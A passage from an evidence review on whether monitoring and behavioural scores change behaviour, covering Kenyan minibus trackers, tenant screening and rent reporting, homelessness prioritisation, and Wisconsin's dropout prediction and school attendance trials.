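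For *Monitoring in Small Firms*, Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer (2024) fitted 255 minibuses with trackers and gave about half the owners, chosen at random, access to the data through a phone app for six months. The app showed where the bus had been, how long and how far it had driven, and any speeding or harsh manoeuvres.

All the drivers knew about the tracker, but the researchers did not tell them whether the vehicle's owner could see the data. Because both groups were recorded, the experiment measures the effect of giving the owner information, not the effect of recording alone.

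When bus owners had the data, their drivers took fewer damaging routes and worked longer. *Monitoring in Target Contracts* (Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer, 2021), an earlier version of the study, reports that repair costs were 46% lower by the sixth month, a saving of about $2 a day. The buses ran almost an hour and a half longer each day, and 14-hour days were already normal for drivers. *Transit systems in Kenya demonstrate some potential upsides of worker monitoring technologies* (UC Santa Cruz, 2024), a summary by one researcher's university, reports that owners' profits rose by almost 14% by the fourth month.

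Owners also lowered the daily target by about 4% or 5%, though in the 2021 version this change is not statistically significant. A lower target gives the driver less reason to take risks to reach it. So monitoring worked partly by changing the deal between owner and driver, which has no close equivalent in car insurance. It also made it harder for drivers to hide fares. The tracker did not count passengers, but owners could estimate what a bus had earned from how far it had gone. *The Impact of Monitoring Technologies on Contracts and Employee Behavior* (Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer, 2019), the first version of the study, reports that the amount drivers kept back without telling owners fell by about $1 a day, or 16%.

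It is hard to say whether drivers were better off. UC Santa Cruz reports the published finding that 98% preferred driving with the device because owners trusted them more, though drivers may have been reluctant to criticise a device that their employer liked. They also earned no more for their longer hours. The 2021 version uses an economic model to estimate that monitoring was worth $41 to the average owner and left the average driver $31 worse off. The model counts harder work against the arrangement but leaves out the value of being trusted, so it may overstate the drivers' loss.

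The trackers did not make passengers safer. Owners could see speeding and harsh braking in the app, but the 2019 version found no significant change in unsafe driving, and speeding stayed the same. The university describes a reduction in "risky" driving, but this was mainly a reduction in risk to the vehicle. Owners pay directly when a driver ruins the suspension on a dirt road, but speeding past pedestrians usually costs them nothing and may bring in more fares.

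The researchers then paid some drivers small amounts of cash for driving safely. Safety violations fell, then rose again when the payments stopped. *Safer Driving for a Price* (Schönholzer, Lane and Kelley, 2026) confirmed both results in a newer trial of 203 minibuses. Payments cut speeding by 29% and harsh braking by 13%, but the improvement faded quickly.

Drivers in the trial moved very little of their dangerous driving to times when nobody was monitoring them, unlike the American truckers, who switched to a different offence. One likely reason is that the payments rewarded safe driving itself, while electronic logs restricted working hours and left truckers with a strong reason to speed. The overall effect in Kenya was still small. A combined index of safe driving improved by about a tenth of a standard deviation, enough to move an average driver from the 50th percentile to about the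 54th.

### Can reputation replace money?

All of these schemes rely on money or legal penalties, but a public score could also work through reputation. *The Effect of Incentive Structures on Driver Behavior and Urban Road Safety* (Adego, Demeke and colleagues, 2026) compares reputation with money in a pilot in Addis Ababa. The researchers put trackers in 50 minibuses and counted an alert whenever a driver braked suddenly or exceeded 70 km/h. For six weeks, one group of drivers had their alerts posted weekly in a group chat with other participants. Another group started each week with a bonus of 1,000 birr and lost 100 birr for each alert. A control group got neither.

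Drivers in the group chat triggered about one or two fewer alerts a week. The cash bonus group showed a similar reduction in some calculations and none in others. The numbers are far too small to tell whether reputation works better than money, though the results might suggest it does. Only about two-thirds of the 50 drivers were randomly assigned, roughly 11 to each group, because the rest got the programme they had said they preferred. Adego and colleagues call their results very preliminary.

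The bonus could also run out before the week ended. A driver who triggered ten alerts by Wednesday had lost all 1,000 birr and had no further financial reason to slow down until the next week. The public count had no such limit. When asked what each programme was worth to them, drivers valued the cash programme more highly, both before and after trying the two.

Other people's opinions can also make driving worse. Adego and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Raisaro of motorbike taxi drivers in Uganda, who admired speeding. Payments for safe driving worked partly because they gave drivers an acceptable excuse to slow down. In a group like that, a public safety ranking might win admiration for the least safe drivers.

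Passengers may be a better audience than other drivers because they are the ones in danger. In an experiment by Habyarimana and Jack, which needed no tracker or score, stickers inside Kenyan minibuses urged passengers to complain about reckless driving. Accidents, which are a better outcome measure than braking or speeding, fell by 25% to 30%, according to the 2019 paper by Kelley and colleagues.

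The Addis Ababa ranking covered only driving, and the people who saw it did the same job on the same roads. A general social score would combine unrelated behaviour and show the result to people who don't know what produced it. A driver who sees ten alerts knows what to do about them, but someone with a low score built from bills, complaints and online posts may not know what to change. Even a clear success in Addis Ababa would therefore be weak evidence that such a score could improve behaviour.

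### What separates changing behaviour from sorting people

How much a scheme can sort people depends on whether they can choose to join. Illinois employees could decline, and those who took part were healthier from the start. Truckers had little choice about the logging devices, so the fall in hours violations can't be due to careful drivers volunteering. A voluntary scheme may still change behaviour, as the one in Jin and Vasserman's study did.

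Behaviour changed most clearly where someone rewarded or penalised a particular action that people could control. The Kenyan research is the best evidence for this because the setting and type of work stayed the same while the incentives differed. Speeding did not change when only the owners had the data, but it fell when drivers earned money for safety. Similarly, in Illinois, screening earned a reward and became more common, while unrewarded gym visits did not change. Information did little in either place unless the person who received it had a reason to act.

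Some schemes both sort people and change behaviour. In another Kenyan experiment that Adego and colleagues describe, researchers gave passengers on long-distance routes pamphlets showing which minibus companies were safest. Passengers moved to those companies, and some of the companies then became safer. Both effects made the average journey safer, because a passenger who switches to a safer company travels more safely. Switching insurers doesn't in itself make a safe driver's journeys safer, because the driver, car and roads stay the same.

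Even a real change in behaviour is useful only if it affects the outcome that matters. Electronic logs changed truckers' behaviour more than most telematics programmes change driving, yet crashes did not fall. To avoid this, an organisation has to measure the outcome separately from the score and look for other ways people under pressure might make up for what they lose because of the score.

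## Would a behavioural score change how tenants behave?

Nobody appears to have tested whether a tenant screening score changes how tenants behave. The nearest evidence comes from trials in which landlords reported rent payments to credit bureaus. The published results mainly concern credit scores and don't show whether people paid their rent more reliably. A screening score would probably change behaviour less than a driving score does, because a driver can earn a better score this week by slowing down, while a tenant's score may depend on something that happened years ago.

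### How landlords screen applicants

Tenant screening companies collect records about applicants and sell reports to landlords. *Rental Housing* (2025), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, lists the usual contents of these reports: credit and criminal history, employment and income, and past rent payments or evictions. Some companies use machine learning to predict how reliable a tenant will be, and give the landlord a score or a recommendation. None of the inputs GAO lists comes from social media.

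Hundreds of small companies and a few large ones sell tenant screening reports, according to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Tenant Background Checks Market Report*. Applicants usually pay for the report. Most landlords use some form of screening technology, and the share could be as high as 90%, according to the housing magazine Shelterforce (2025). CRE Daily's *AI Tenant Screening Worsens Housing Access, Discrimination* cites a survey by the campaign group TechEquity that put the share at two-thirds and found that 37% of landlords relied solely on the screening recommendation.

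These reports rarely include rental payment history, the most relevant behaviour. Consumer Attorneys' *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, a law firm's summary of the bureau's findings, gives the share that do as 1.7% to 2.3%. Most landlords therefore have to judge whether an applicant will pay rent from how they handled other bills and whether a previous landlord took them to court.

Landlords may not know what produced a recommendation either. Advocacy groups told GAO that some algorithms come with no disclosure of which data they used or how they weighted them. Georgetown Law's *The Discriminatory Impacts of AI-Powered Tenant Screening Programs* gives the example of CrimSAFE, a criminal-record filter that puts traffic accidents in the same category as vandalism, so a landlord who wants to exclude vandals must also exclude people who have been in traffic accidents.

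Applicants have a legal right to dispute errors, but many landlords don't consistently tell them so, according to The MReport, a mortgage trade publication. Some renters who tried to correct a report found the same mistake in the next one. The bureau received about 26,700 complaints about screening between January 2019 and September 2022, and about 17,200 of them concerned inaccurate information. These counts don't measure how common errors are, because people with accurate reports have less reason to complain.

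In April 2024 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) advised landlords to let applicants challenge negative information, and advised screening companies to give all relevant reasons for a denial. By February 2025 it had taken this guidance off its website. HUD told GAO that it had removed the guidance for a policy review but that the guidance remained in effect.

The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *AI Tenant Screening* (2026) warns that AI screening systems can't weigh an applicant's circumstances. Landlords who automatically reject anyone with an eviction record don't weigh those circumstances either, and the coalition acknowledges that AI worsens an existing problem. One company in GAO's review lets renters check their information and add an explanation before they apply.

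### What could an applicant change?

The answer depends on how long a record takes to build and how long it lasts. The two most widely used US credit scores are VantageScore, which can rate someone who has an account with one month of history, and FICO, which needs six months, according to *Building Credit with Rent Data* (Toh, 2026), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City. Negative records last much longer. A report of missed rent could keep a family from finding a new home for up to seven years, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Even the Catch-22s Come with Catch-22s* (2022).

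| Record | What the applicant could do | When the score might improve | Would they be a better tenant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent payments | Pay on time and have the payments reported | After one to six months for someone with no credit score | Yes, if they had been paying late |
| Other debts | Pay card and loan bills on time | Over the following months | Perhaps, but the money can't also go towards rent |
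| Income | Earn more, or forge a pay slip | At the next application | Only if the income is real |
| An earlier eviction or missed rent | Correct any errors, then wait | After up to seven years | Waiting makes no difference |

Credit scores can even encourage people to put rent last. Suppose a tenant has $900 and owes $850 in rent and $100 on a credit card. If they pay the rent in full, their card payment will be late, which may lower their credit score. If they pay the card in full, they will be $50 short on rent, but their credit record will stay clean as long as the landlord doesn't report rent. Only 13% of renters had their rent reported to credit bureaus in 2025, according to a survey that Toh cites.

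Screening might still influence people before they apply. A tenant who knows that future landlords will see an eviction record may try harder to pay the rent. But the threat of eviction already gives them a strong reason to pay, and no study has measured how much the fear of a bad score adds.

CDT (2023), a digital rights group, points out that landlords judge people on old records even after their lives have changed. Someone who lost a job, fell behind on rent and then spent four years in steady work may still look risky. A score gives them no incentive to behave differently if nothing they do now will change it.

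### What happens when landlords report rent?

Rent reporting is closer to telematics because it records what a tenant does every month. "Positive-only" reporting sends the credit bureau only records of on-time payments, while "full-file" reporting also includes late and missed ones. Some landlords report rent to encourage punctual payment, and California requires many landlords to offer tenants positive-only reporting.

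*Rent Reporting Can Positively Impact Credit Visibility and Credit Scores Among Renters* (Harati, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which the Urban Institute, a research organisation, recruited 269 renters at six subsidised housing developments in 2021 and 2022. Some had their on-time payments reported immediately. The control group waited four months, according to GlobeSt's *Rent Reporting Emerges as a Must-Have Amenity for Credit-Conscious Renters* (2025).

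Reporting raised the share of renters with a VantageScore by 12 percentage points and their likelihood of having a near-prime score (at least 601) by 25%. (The Real Deal's *Tenant Rent Payment Reporting on the Rise* gives 12% for the near-prime result, which appears to be the figure for having any score.) The trial found no significant effect on the likelihood of having a prime score (at least 661), but it was too small to detect a moderate effect.

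These are real benefits for someone who needs a loan or a flat, but they don't show that anyone behaved differently. A tenant who had paid on time for ten years could get a score for the first time simply because the landlord began reporting. Positive-only reporting leaves out late payments, like a telematics device that recorded only good trips, so a tenant who sometimes pays late could benefit too.

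Other trials may provide better evidence on behaviour. NEFE's *New Pathways for Credit Building*, a project page from a financial education charity, describes a randomised trial designed to measure late payments and evictions as well as credit scores, but gives no results. HUD has commissioned a larger study in public housing in six cities. According to HUD's *Rent Reporting Informed Consent Form*, a computerised lottery may decide which volunteers' rent the housing agency reports, for up to 24 months. The researchers collect rent payment records, so they could check whether people began to pay more reliably. In its *Supporting Statement Part A Moving to Work Asset Building Cohort Evaluation*, HUD planned the follow-up for late 2025 and early 2026, but no results appear to be available yet.

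The property software company RentRedi claims that its reporting service increases on-time payments by 13%. Tenants who used the service paid 93% of charges on time, compared with 82% for those who didn't. The difference is 11 percentage points, or 13% of the lower figure. But tenants chose whether to enrol, and people who expect to pay on time have the most to gain from having their payments reported.

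RentRedi also compared tenants with similar credit scores. Among those with poor to fair credit, users paid 93% of charges on time and non-users about 80%. Comparing similar scores removes some of the selection effect, but not differences in job security or savings. In the Illinois wellness experiment, adjusting for many more differences still left a large gap between participants and non-participants that the programme had not caused. RentRedi's gap widened in 2021, when many people were losing their jobs. That could mean non-users had less secure incomes, though it could also mean users tried harder to protect their credit.

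Few tenants pay for rent reporting when it is optional. TurboTenant, another software company, charges $4.99 a month or $47.88 a year. It told GlobeSt that 176,836 landlords provided data but only 16,677 tenants had subscribed. The company blames low awareness. The fee probably also puts off the tenants whose behaviour would have to change, because they are already struggling to pay rent.

In a 2025 survey, 80% of respondents said they would be more likely to pay on time if someone reported their payments, according to The Real Deal, but saying so committed them to nothing. A field experiment by Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, cited by RentRedi, provides stronger evidence. Student loan borrowers who learned that they could look up their credit score made fewer late payments. This suggests that drawing attention to a score can change how people pay a debt. Rent may be different, because a tenant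 who falls behind already risks losing their home.

### Tenants who can't pay

Full-file reporting gives tenants a stronger incentive because a missed payment can lower their score. It also does more harm to people who miss payments because they have no money. Toh used a 2024 Federal Reserve survey to estimate how many renters are in each position. About 60% of renters rated their credit as fair or worse, didn't know their rating or didn't give one. Of these, 71.6% had kept up with their rent:

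0.716 × 59.9% ≈ 43% of all renters

These renters would probably see the largest gains from either kind of reporting. The other 17% had fallen behind on rent. Positive-only reporting might help them a little, while full-file reporting could lower their scores. The estimate relies on people's own assessments of their credit and assumes that reporting doesn't change how they pay. If full-file reporting made some of the 17% pay on time, fewer would see their scores fall.

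How many tenants could respond to a score by paying on time depends on why they missed payments. An incentive can influence a tenant who forgot or chose to pay another bill first, but mostly not one who has lost a job. In September 2020, about one in four Black and Asian renters and one in five Latino renters said they were behind on rent, compared with one in nine white renters, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC). Full-file reporting during the pandemic would have made a temporary loss of income a lasting obstacle to renting.

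### What default costs a landlord

Landlords can benefit from screening even if it changes nobody's behaviour. *Nonpayment and Eviction in the Rental Housing Market* (Humphries, Nelson and colleagues, 2024) uses the accounts of property management firms in low-income neighbourhoods, mostly in Chicago and other Midwestern cities. The records cover nearly 6,000 tenancies that began between 2015 and 2019, and half of the tenants missed at least one month's rent.

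The table separates tenants who had housing vouchers from those who didn't. With a voucher, the government pays part of the rent directly to a private landlord.

| | No voucher | Voucher |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rent collected | 86.2% | 96.7% |
| Tenants whose landlord began an eviction | 30.1% | 11.9% |
| Average debt on moving out | $1,579 | $611 |

Tenants who faced eviction owed an average of 3.5 months' rent when they left. Humphries and colleagues estimate that filing for eviction costs the landlord another two to three months' rent, including legal fees, time and trouble. The total is about six months' rent, not counting the time the home stands empty afterwards. A large firm can spread this loss over hundreds of homes, but a landlord who owns only one may struggle to pay the mortgage.

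Waiting for tenants to catch up is also risky. Of those who fell one month behind for the first time, 39% eventually repaid everything they owed, compared with 11% of those who fell two months behind. The researchers estimate that 85% of evicted tenants would have missed at least three of the next 12 months' rent if they had stayed. Landlords therefore have good reason to want a warning before they accept a tenant.

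That warning is difficult to give. The firms told the researchers that they found it hard to predict how much a tenant would pay after a first missed payment, even with that tenant's full payment history. A screening company usually has less relevant information. The study measures the cost of default but doesn't measure how well screening scores predict it. VantageScore's *New Analysis Finds Millions of Renters Become Mortgage Eligible* claims that adding rent history to its credit score identifies up to 11% more defaults, but those are defaults on credit, not rent, and the company sells the score.

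Even an accurate screening score would mainly shift the cost of default to someone else. A landlord who rejects a risky applicant avoids the loss, but another landlord may accept the applicant and take on the risk. If nobody accepts them, they may become homeless. Telematics can reduce total crashes if drivers slow down, but rejecting an applicant doesn't by itself make them more able to pay.

### Louis v. SafeRent

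Mary Louis and Monica Douglas, two Black applicants with housing vouchers, sued the screening company SafeRent in May 2022. They alleged that its score had a disparate impact because it gave disproportionately low ratings to Black and Hispanic voucher holders. According to *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al*, a summary by their lawyers at Cohen Milstein, the score counted debts unrelated to renting but ignored the voucher, which on average covers more than 73% of the rent. Landlords could not adjust the score to account for the voucher.

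The Midwestern figures suggest why this matters. Voucher landlords failed to collect 3.3% of the rent. If the tenant's own share is 27%, and the authority always pays the rest, then tenants left about 12% of their share unpaid:

3.3% / 27% ≈ 12%

Tenants without vouchers left 13.8% of their rent unpaid. Tenants with and without vouchers seem to have been about equally reliable in paying their own share, but the landlord lost far less when the government paid most of the rent. This calculation is rough because it combines figures from different places, and Humphries and colleagues assumed that all subsidies arrived in full. Still, a score based only on the tenant's finances can overstate the landlord's risk.

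SafeRent argued that it wasn't liable because landlords made the final decision, according to ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*. In July 2023 the judge let the claims under the Fair Housing Act, the federal law against housing discrimination, go ahead. She found the plaintiffs had adequately alleged that landlords relied solely on the score.

The parties then settled for $2.275 million, and the court gave final approval on November 20, 2024. For five years, SafeRent may not include a score or a score-based recommendation in its reports on voucher holders. Landlords who want a score must certify that the applicant has no voucher, according to Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent’s $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024). A third party acceptable to the plaintiffs must validate any new screening score that SafeRent develops and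 plans to use, Fortune (2024) reports.

The court never decided whether the score was discriminatory or how well it predicted unpaid rent. The *Final Approval Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, 2024) dismissed the claims against SafeRent and states that the settlement is not an admission of liability. The two classes included only voucher holders who had sought homes in Massachusetts. The terms bind only SafeRent, although Cohen Milstein calls them a baseline for screening companies nationwide. Applicants without vouchers can still get low scores because of old card debts.

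### When a worse score brings help sooner

Homelessness services also score people, but there a worse score can help someone get a home. Los Angeles has about 75,000 homeless people and 22,266 permanent housing units, most of them already occupied. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (Johnston, Koumoundouros et al., 2025) describes how the city has used a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT to decide who gets help first. Its 35 questions cover housing history, health, risks and daily life, and the answers give a score from 0 to 17, where a higher score means greater vulnerability. In the past, anyone who scored at least 8 could join the priority list for permanent housing with support services.

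Someone who scored 7 therefore had a reason to report one more problem. They might invent one, which would be gaming, or admit to one they would rather keep private, which would make the score more accurate. The agencies withhold some information about the process, partly to stop people from gaming it. But people who don't know the rules may fail to mention something that would qualify them.

The questionnaire had other faults. White clients tended to score higher than others, and the answers did not measure vulnerability accurately. Its creators had never intended it for matching people with homes. Los Angeles has adopted a revised version of the questionnaire and now uses the score to decide who is eligible instead of to rank people.

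In 2020, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, replaced the questionnaire with the Allegheny Housing Assessment. This tool uses county records to predict whether someone who stays homeless will go to jail, enter hospital for mental health treatment or make frequent emergency room visits within a year. People with a higher predicted risk get priority for housing. Records are harder to fake than questionnaire answers, but a person who has avoided hospitals or just arrived from another county may get a low score because the county has few records on them.

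In theory, the tool also rewards people for going to the emergency room more often. Few people are likely to seek a jail sentence to improve their chances of a flat, but someone living in a car who stays out of jail may wait longer than someone who doesn't. No study seems to have tested whether people respond to this incentive. The incentive would be hard to remove, because any system that gives homes to those most in need rewards people for appearing to be in need.

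Public housing agencies often ration help by priority category instead of by score. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites research on housing vouchers that found these categories mix several aims, such as meeting health needs and favouring people with local ties. The paper also argues that accurate predictions don't necessarily improve people's lives. For example, the person most likely to enter hospital may not be the one a home would help most.

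### Making a home depend on behaviour

Housing First programmes give homeless people a home without first requiring them to accept treatment or stop drinking or using drugs. Randomised trials comparing these programmes with others provide evidence on whether making housing conditional changes behaviour, though the trials did not test behavioural scores.

In a New York trial published in 2004, Tsemberis, Gulcur and Nakae randomly assigned 225 homeless people with both mental illness and addiction problems either to immediate housing (Housing First) or to programmes that made housing depend on treatment and sobriety. The Housing First group found homes sooner and were more likely to keep them. The other group used more addiction treatment, but the researchers found no difference between the groups in drug and alcohol use or psychiatric symptoms.

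A later Canadian trial, At Home/Chez Soi, involved about 2,000 people in five cities and also found that Housing First participants spent much more time in stable housing than people who used the ordinary services. But the Housing First participants also received rent subsidies and support from dedicated teams, so the trial can't isolate the effect of dropping the conditions. The two groups in New York also lived in different kinds of housing.

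The New York result resembles the one for American truckers, whose logged hours improved without a fall in crashes. People attended more treatment, as the programme required, but there was no detectable change in the problem that treatment was meant to solve. The conditional group would have done better on a score that counted treatment sessions, even though they spent less time housed.

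## Would a behavioural score change how pupils and families behave?

Whether a score would change behaviour seems to depend on who sees the information and whether they already knew it. In randomised trials, telling parents how much school their children had missed slightly reduced absences. Offering pupils a certificate for perfect attendance did not reduce them on average, and sending one as a surprise slightly increased them. Wisconsin scored pupils' risk of dropping out for about ten years, but it showed the scores to school staff, so any effect had to come mainly from what the staff did.

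### How schools use scores

Schools can use records of behaviour to predict which pupils need help, to reward or punish conduct, or to decide who gets a place or moves up a grade.

Many schools already use data to predict which pupils will struggle. In a US government survey, 52% of respondents had early warning systems, which flag pupils at risk of dropping out, by the 2014–15 school year. Liu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that their use was still growing. In a more recent survey by CDT, 55% of teachers said their schools used data to predict which pupils were at risk of doing badly, according to CSBA's *Survey highlights need for parent engagement around tech-use in schools*.

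Rewards and punishments range from attendance certificates to discipline for what a pupil types on a school laptop. Some schools also use digital hall passes, which limit pupils' time out of class and collect data on their movements, according to Brookings' *As surveillance grows, student privacy protections lag*.

In Chile, pupils have to meet an attendance requirement to move up a grade. In a trial reported in *Reducing Parent–School Information Gaps and Improving Education Outcomes* (Berlinski, Busso and colleagues, 2025), 27% of the control group did not meet it. An admission score that combined attendance with conduct and online activity would go much further. Trials of awards and messages to parents give only limited evidence of how families would respond to such a score.

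### Wisconsin's dropout score

Wisconsin launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. It estimated each middle school pupil's chance of graduating from high school on time, meaning within four years of starting. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) used the state's data and models to test whether the system worked.

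The score was only partly behavioural. It combined more than 40 facts about each pupil, including attendance, discipline, test scores, race, sex and family income, with facts about the school, such as its size. Every year the state trained new models on the five most recent cohorts whose graduation results it knew. The 2020–21 model for eighth graders (aged about 13 or 14) used data from pupils who had been in eighth grade five to nine years earlier.

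The models gave each pupil a score between 0 and 1. The state allowed a margin of about 0.03 either side and compared the result with a cut-off of 0.785:

| Label | Score | Share of pupils | Graduated on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Below about 0.755 | 11% | Under 70% |
| Moderate risk | About 0.755 to 0.815 | 6% | 83% |
| Low risk | Above about 0.815 | The rest | Nearly 97% |

The score ranked pupils reasonably well. In a random pair of pupils where one graduated on time and the other didn't, the on-time graduate would have the higher score about 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

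To find out whether the high-risk label helped, Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils just below the cut-off with pupils just above it. A pupil with a score of 0.754 is almost identical to one with 0.756, but only the first gets the label. This method is called a regression discontinuity design, and the equation is

Y = α + τD + γ(u − 0.785) + βD(u − 0.785)

where Y is 1 if the pupil graduated on time and 0 if not, u is the score plus its margin, and D is 1 if the pupil got the high-risk label. The terms with γ and β allow graduation to rise smoothly with the score on each side of the cut-off. That leaves τ as the sudden jump at the cut-off, which is the effect of the label.

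The estimate of τ was 4.8 percentage points, based on 1,888 pupils. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.0 points to a rise of 11.6, so the label may have helped a good deal or not at all. The estimate applies only to pupils near the cut-off, so it can't show how the label affected a pupil with a score of 0.3, who would have had it under almost any rule.

The state recommended that schools help high-risk pupils first but did not require it, and labelling a pupil does not in itself provide a tutor. Other trials also suggest that a warning alone does little. In one described by Perdomo and colleagues, about half of 73 Midwestern schools adopted an early warning system. After a year, slightly fewer of their pupils were chronically absent, but suspensions and low grades had not changed. (*Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports that the same trial also reduced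 course failures.) By contrast, Liu and colleagues report that advice guided by students' data raised graduation by 7 points in a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University. Those students got advisers as well as predictions, but they were also older and had already reached university.

### Why the school predicted almost as well as the pupil

Perdomo and colleagues then built two new models with data on about 160,000 pupils. One used all the data, and the other used only facts about schools and districts, so it gave every pupil at the same school the same score. They tested both on another 40,000 pupils and looked at the 11% whom each model rated most at risk. In the group picked with individual data, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% in the group picked with school and district data alone.

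The gap matters less than it seems to. Suppose that extra help raises any struggling pupil's chance of graduating by 5 points. Wisconsin has about 65,000 pupils in each grade, so helping 11% of them would produce

65,000 × 0.11 × 0.05 ≈ 360 more graduates

whichever model chose them. This assumes that the help works equally well for both groups, which nobody has tested. If it works best for pupils in the most trouble, individual data would be worth more. But the pupils picked by school had better attendance and test scores, so they may have been easier to get across the line.

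School-level data did so well because Wisconsin's districts are heavily segregated by income. Five high schools out of more than 500 produce 10% of the state's dropouts, and over 90% of their pupils qualify for free or reduced-price lunches. Perdomo and colleagues warn that the result may not apply in places like New York City. Choosing pupils by school also misses those who are struggling in good schools, although those schools have fewer such pupils and more staff time for each.

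This result complicates the question of behaviour. A pupil can improve their attendance, but the state could get most of the information it needed to choose whom to help from knowing which school each pupil attended.

### Errors by race

The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, reported that the system was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time when it predicted that a pupil would not graduate on time. That is a harsh way to judge a risk label, because high-risk pupils were still about ten times as likely as low-risk pupils not to graduate on time. But a teacher who sees a pupil's name marked in red may take it as a forecast of failure, even though most high-risk pupils did graduate.

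Privacy International's *Wisconsin schools use early warning system to identify potential dropouts*, a summary of The Markup's investigation, reports that false alarms were 42 percentage points more common for Black pupils than for white pupils, and 18 points more common for Hispanic pupils. But Perdomo and colleagues found that the scores were closer to the truth for non-white pupils, and both findings can be correct. In this example, the overall graduation rates match Wisconsin's in 2019–20, but the other numbers are invented.

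| Per 100 pupils | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Get the high-risk label | 10 | 55 |
| Get the label and graduate | 7 | 33 |
| Don't get the label and graduate | 87 | 42 |
| Share of labelled pupils who graduate | 70% | 60% |
| Share of graduates who had the label | 7% | 44% |

The label is wrong less often for Black pupils here, but a Black pupil who goes on to graduate is about six times as likely to have been given it.

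The scores were also too pessimistic, especially for white pupils. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction explained that a score of 60 out of 100 meant that 60% of similar pupils in the past had graduated on time. But among pupils with a true graduation rate of 80%, white pupils scored around 35 and non-white pupils around 60. A school that helped the lowest scorers first would have reached the white pupils sooner, although both groups were equally at risk.

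Whether a false alarm does harm depends on what the label leads to. If it brings tutoring, a Black pupil who would have graduated anyway gets some unnecessary help, but if it lowers teachers' expectations, the mistake harms the pupil. Perdomo and colleagues got similar results when they looked only at non-white pupils, so there is no sign that the label reduced their chances, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule that out.

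CDT argued in 2023 that civil rights laws should already protect pupils from this kind of discrimination (García Mathewson, *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*, 2023). The department defended itself by saying that it used the past to predict the future so that it could change what happened to pupils (PBS Wisconsin). In October 2023 the department removed the scores from schools' dashboards while it considered changes (The Markup, *We're Not Living a Predicted Life*, 2023).

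That article is by two Black pupils, Mia Townsend and Maurice Newton, who learned about the system only when a reporter contacted them. Like a hidden driving score, a score pupils have never heard of can't change how they behave. Newton thought the words "high risk" would discourage pupils who were already struggling.

### Attendance awards that backfired

*The demotivating effect (and unintended message) of awards* (Robinson, Gallus and colleagues, 2021) tested a reward that pupils did know about. The experiment covered 15,329 pupils in grades 6 to 12 (aged about 11 to 18) in 14 Californian school districts, all of whom had had perfect attendance in at least one month of autumn 2015. In late January 2016, a third got a letter offering a certificate if they missed no school in February. Another third got a surprise certificate for their earlier month of perfect attendance. The rest got nothing.

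The offer made no difference on average in February, but pupils with the surprise certificate missed 8.3% more school than the control group. In March, after the offer had ended, pupils who had been made the offer missed 8.9% more. Both increases were small in days, because the average pupil missed less than one day a month. The surprise certificate caused about one extra day of absence for every 17 pupils who got it. Schools that use awards expect the opposite, and only 2% of the teachers and district leaders Robinson and colleagues surveyed predicted that a surprise award would reduce attendance.

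The researchers think pupils took the wrong message from the award. A certificate for perfect attendance suggests that most pupils don't manage it and that the school doesn't expect them to. A pupil who gets one by surprise also learns that they have done more than enough, and may feel free to take a day off. Pupils could take the same message about what was normal from the offer, but the chance to win may have hidden its effect until February was over.

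To test this, they asked 311 adults aged 18 to 29 to imagine being a tenth grader who had received one of the letters. The answers supported the explanation, but adults imagining a letter are weak evidence about what teenagers thought. The main experiment's results also fit the explanation. Among pupils with low marks, who were probably more surprised by praise from school, 53% of those given the surprise certificate had perfect attendance in February, compared with 60% of the control group. Pupils with high marks hardly reacted. However, the researchers had marks for only 42% of the sample and had not planned this comparison.

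The offer did seem to work for the youngest pupils. Sixth graders missed 0.12 fewer days in February, but the benefit shrank by about 0.035 days with each grade and disappeared around the start of high school. This comparison was also unplanned.

The experiment adds to the evidence from driving that behaviour can get worse when a reward ends. It doesn't show that a valuable reward would fail, because a certificate is worth no money. It is only a rough guide to classroom apps in which teachers give or take away points for conduct, because points come within minutes and can come every day, while the certificate was a single letter. Younger children might respond to points for the same reason that sixth graders responded to the offer, but the March result is a reason to check what happens when the points stop.

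### Telling parents about absences

Messages to parents have a better record. In *Reducing Student Absences at Scale by Targeting Parents' Misbeliefs*, Rogers and Feller ran an experiment with 28,080 Philadelphia households whose children had missed more school than was usual for their grade. A pilot survey had shown that information might help, because parents of children with many absences thought their child had missed an average of 9.6 days, when the true average was 17.8.

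The researchers randomly assigned families to get either no extra mail or one of three kinds of letter, sent up to five times during the school year. The figures for chronic absence, usually defined as missing 18 or more days, come from the What Works Clearinghouse's review of *Reducing Student Absences at Scale* (2026). The clearinghouse, which reviews education research for the US government, gave the trial its highest rating for design.

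| Letters to parents | Average days missed | Chronically absent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0 | 36.0% |
| Reminder that attendance matters | 16.4 | 33.0% |
| Reminder and the child's total absences | 16.0 | 32.4% |
| Reminder, total and comparison with classmates | 15.9 | 31.9% |

Telling parents the total number of absences nearly doubled the effect of the reminder. The comparison with classmates corrected some parents' beliefs but had no clear effect on absences. This suggests that families don't need a ranking or a score, since a plain count reduced absences. The letters cost about $6 for each extra day of attendance, worked about equally well for younger and older children, and also reduced absences among siblings the letters did not mention. *Reducing Student Absenteeism in the Early Grades by Targeting Parental Beliefs* (Robinson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar trial with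 younger children in ten districts, which reduced chronic absence by 15%.

In a trial in Chile, Berlinski and colleagues sent parents weekly and monthly texts about attendance, marks and classroom behaviour for 18 months. About 1,000 children in seven low-income schools took part, and parents in the control group got only general messages from the school. Teachers already recorded all the information in the texts, so the trial measured the effect of sharing it with parents.

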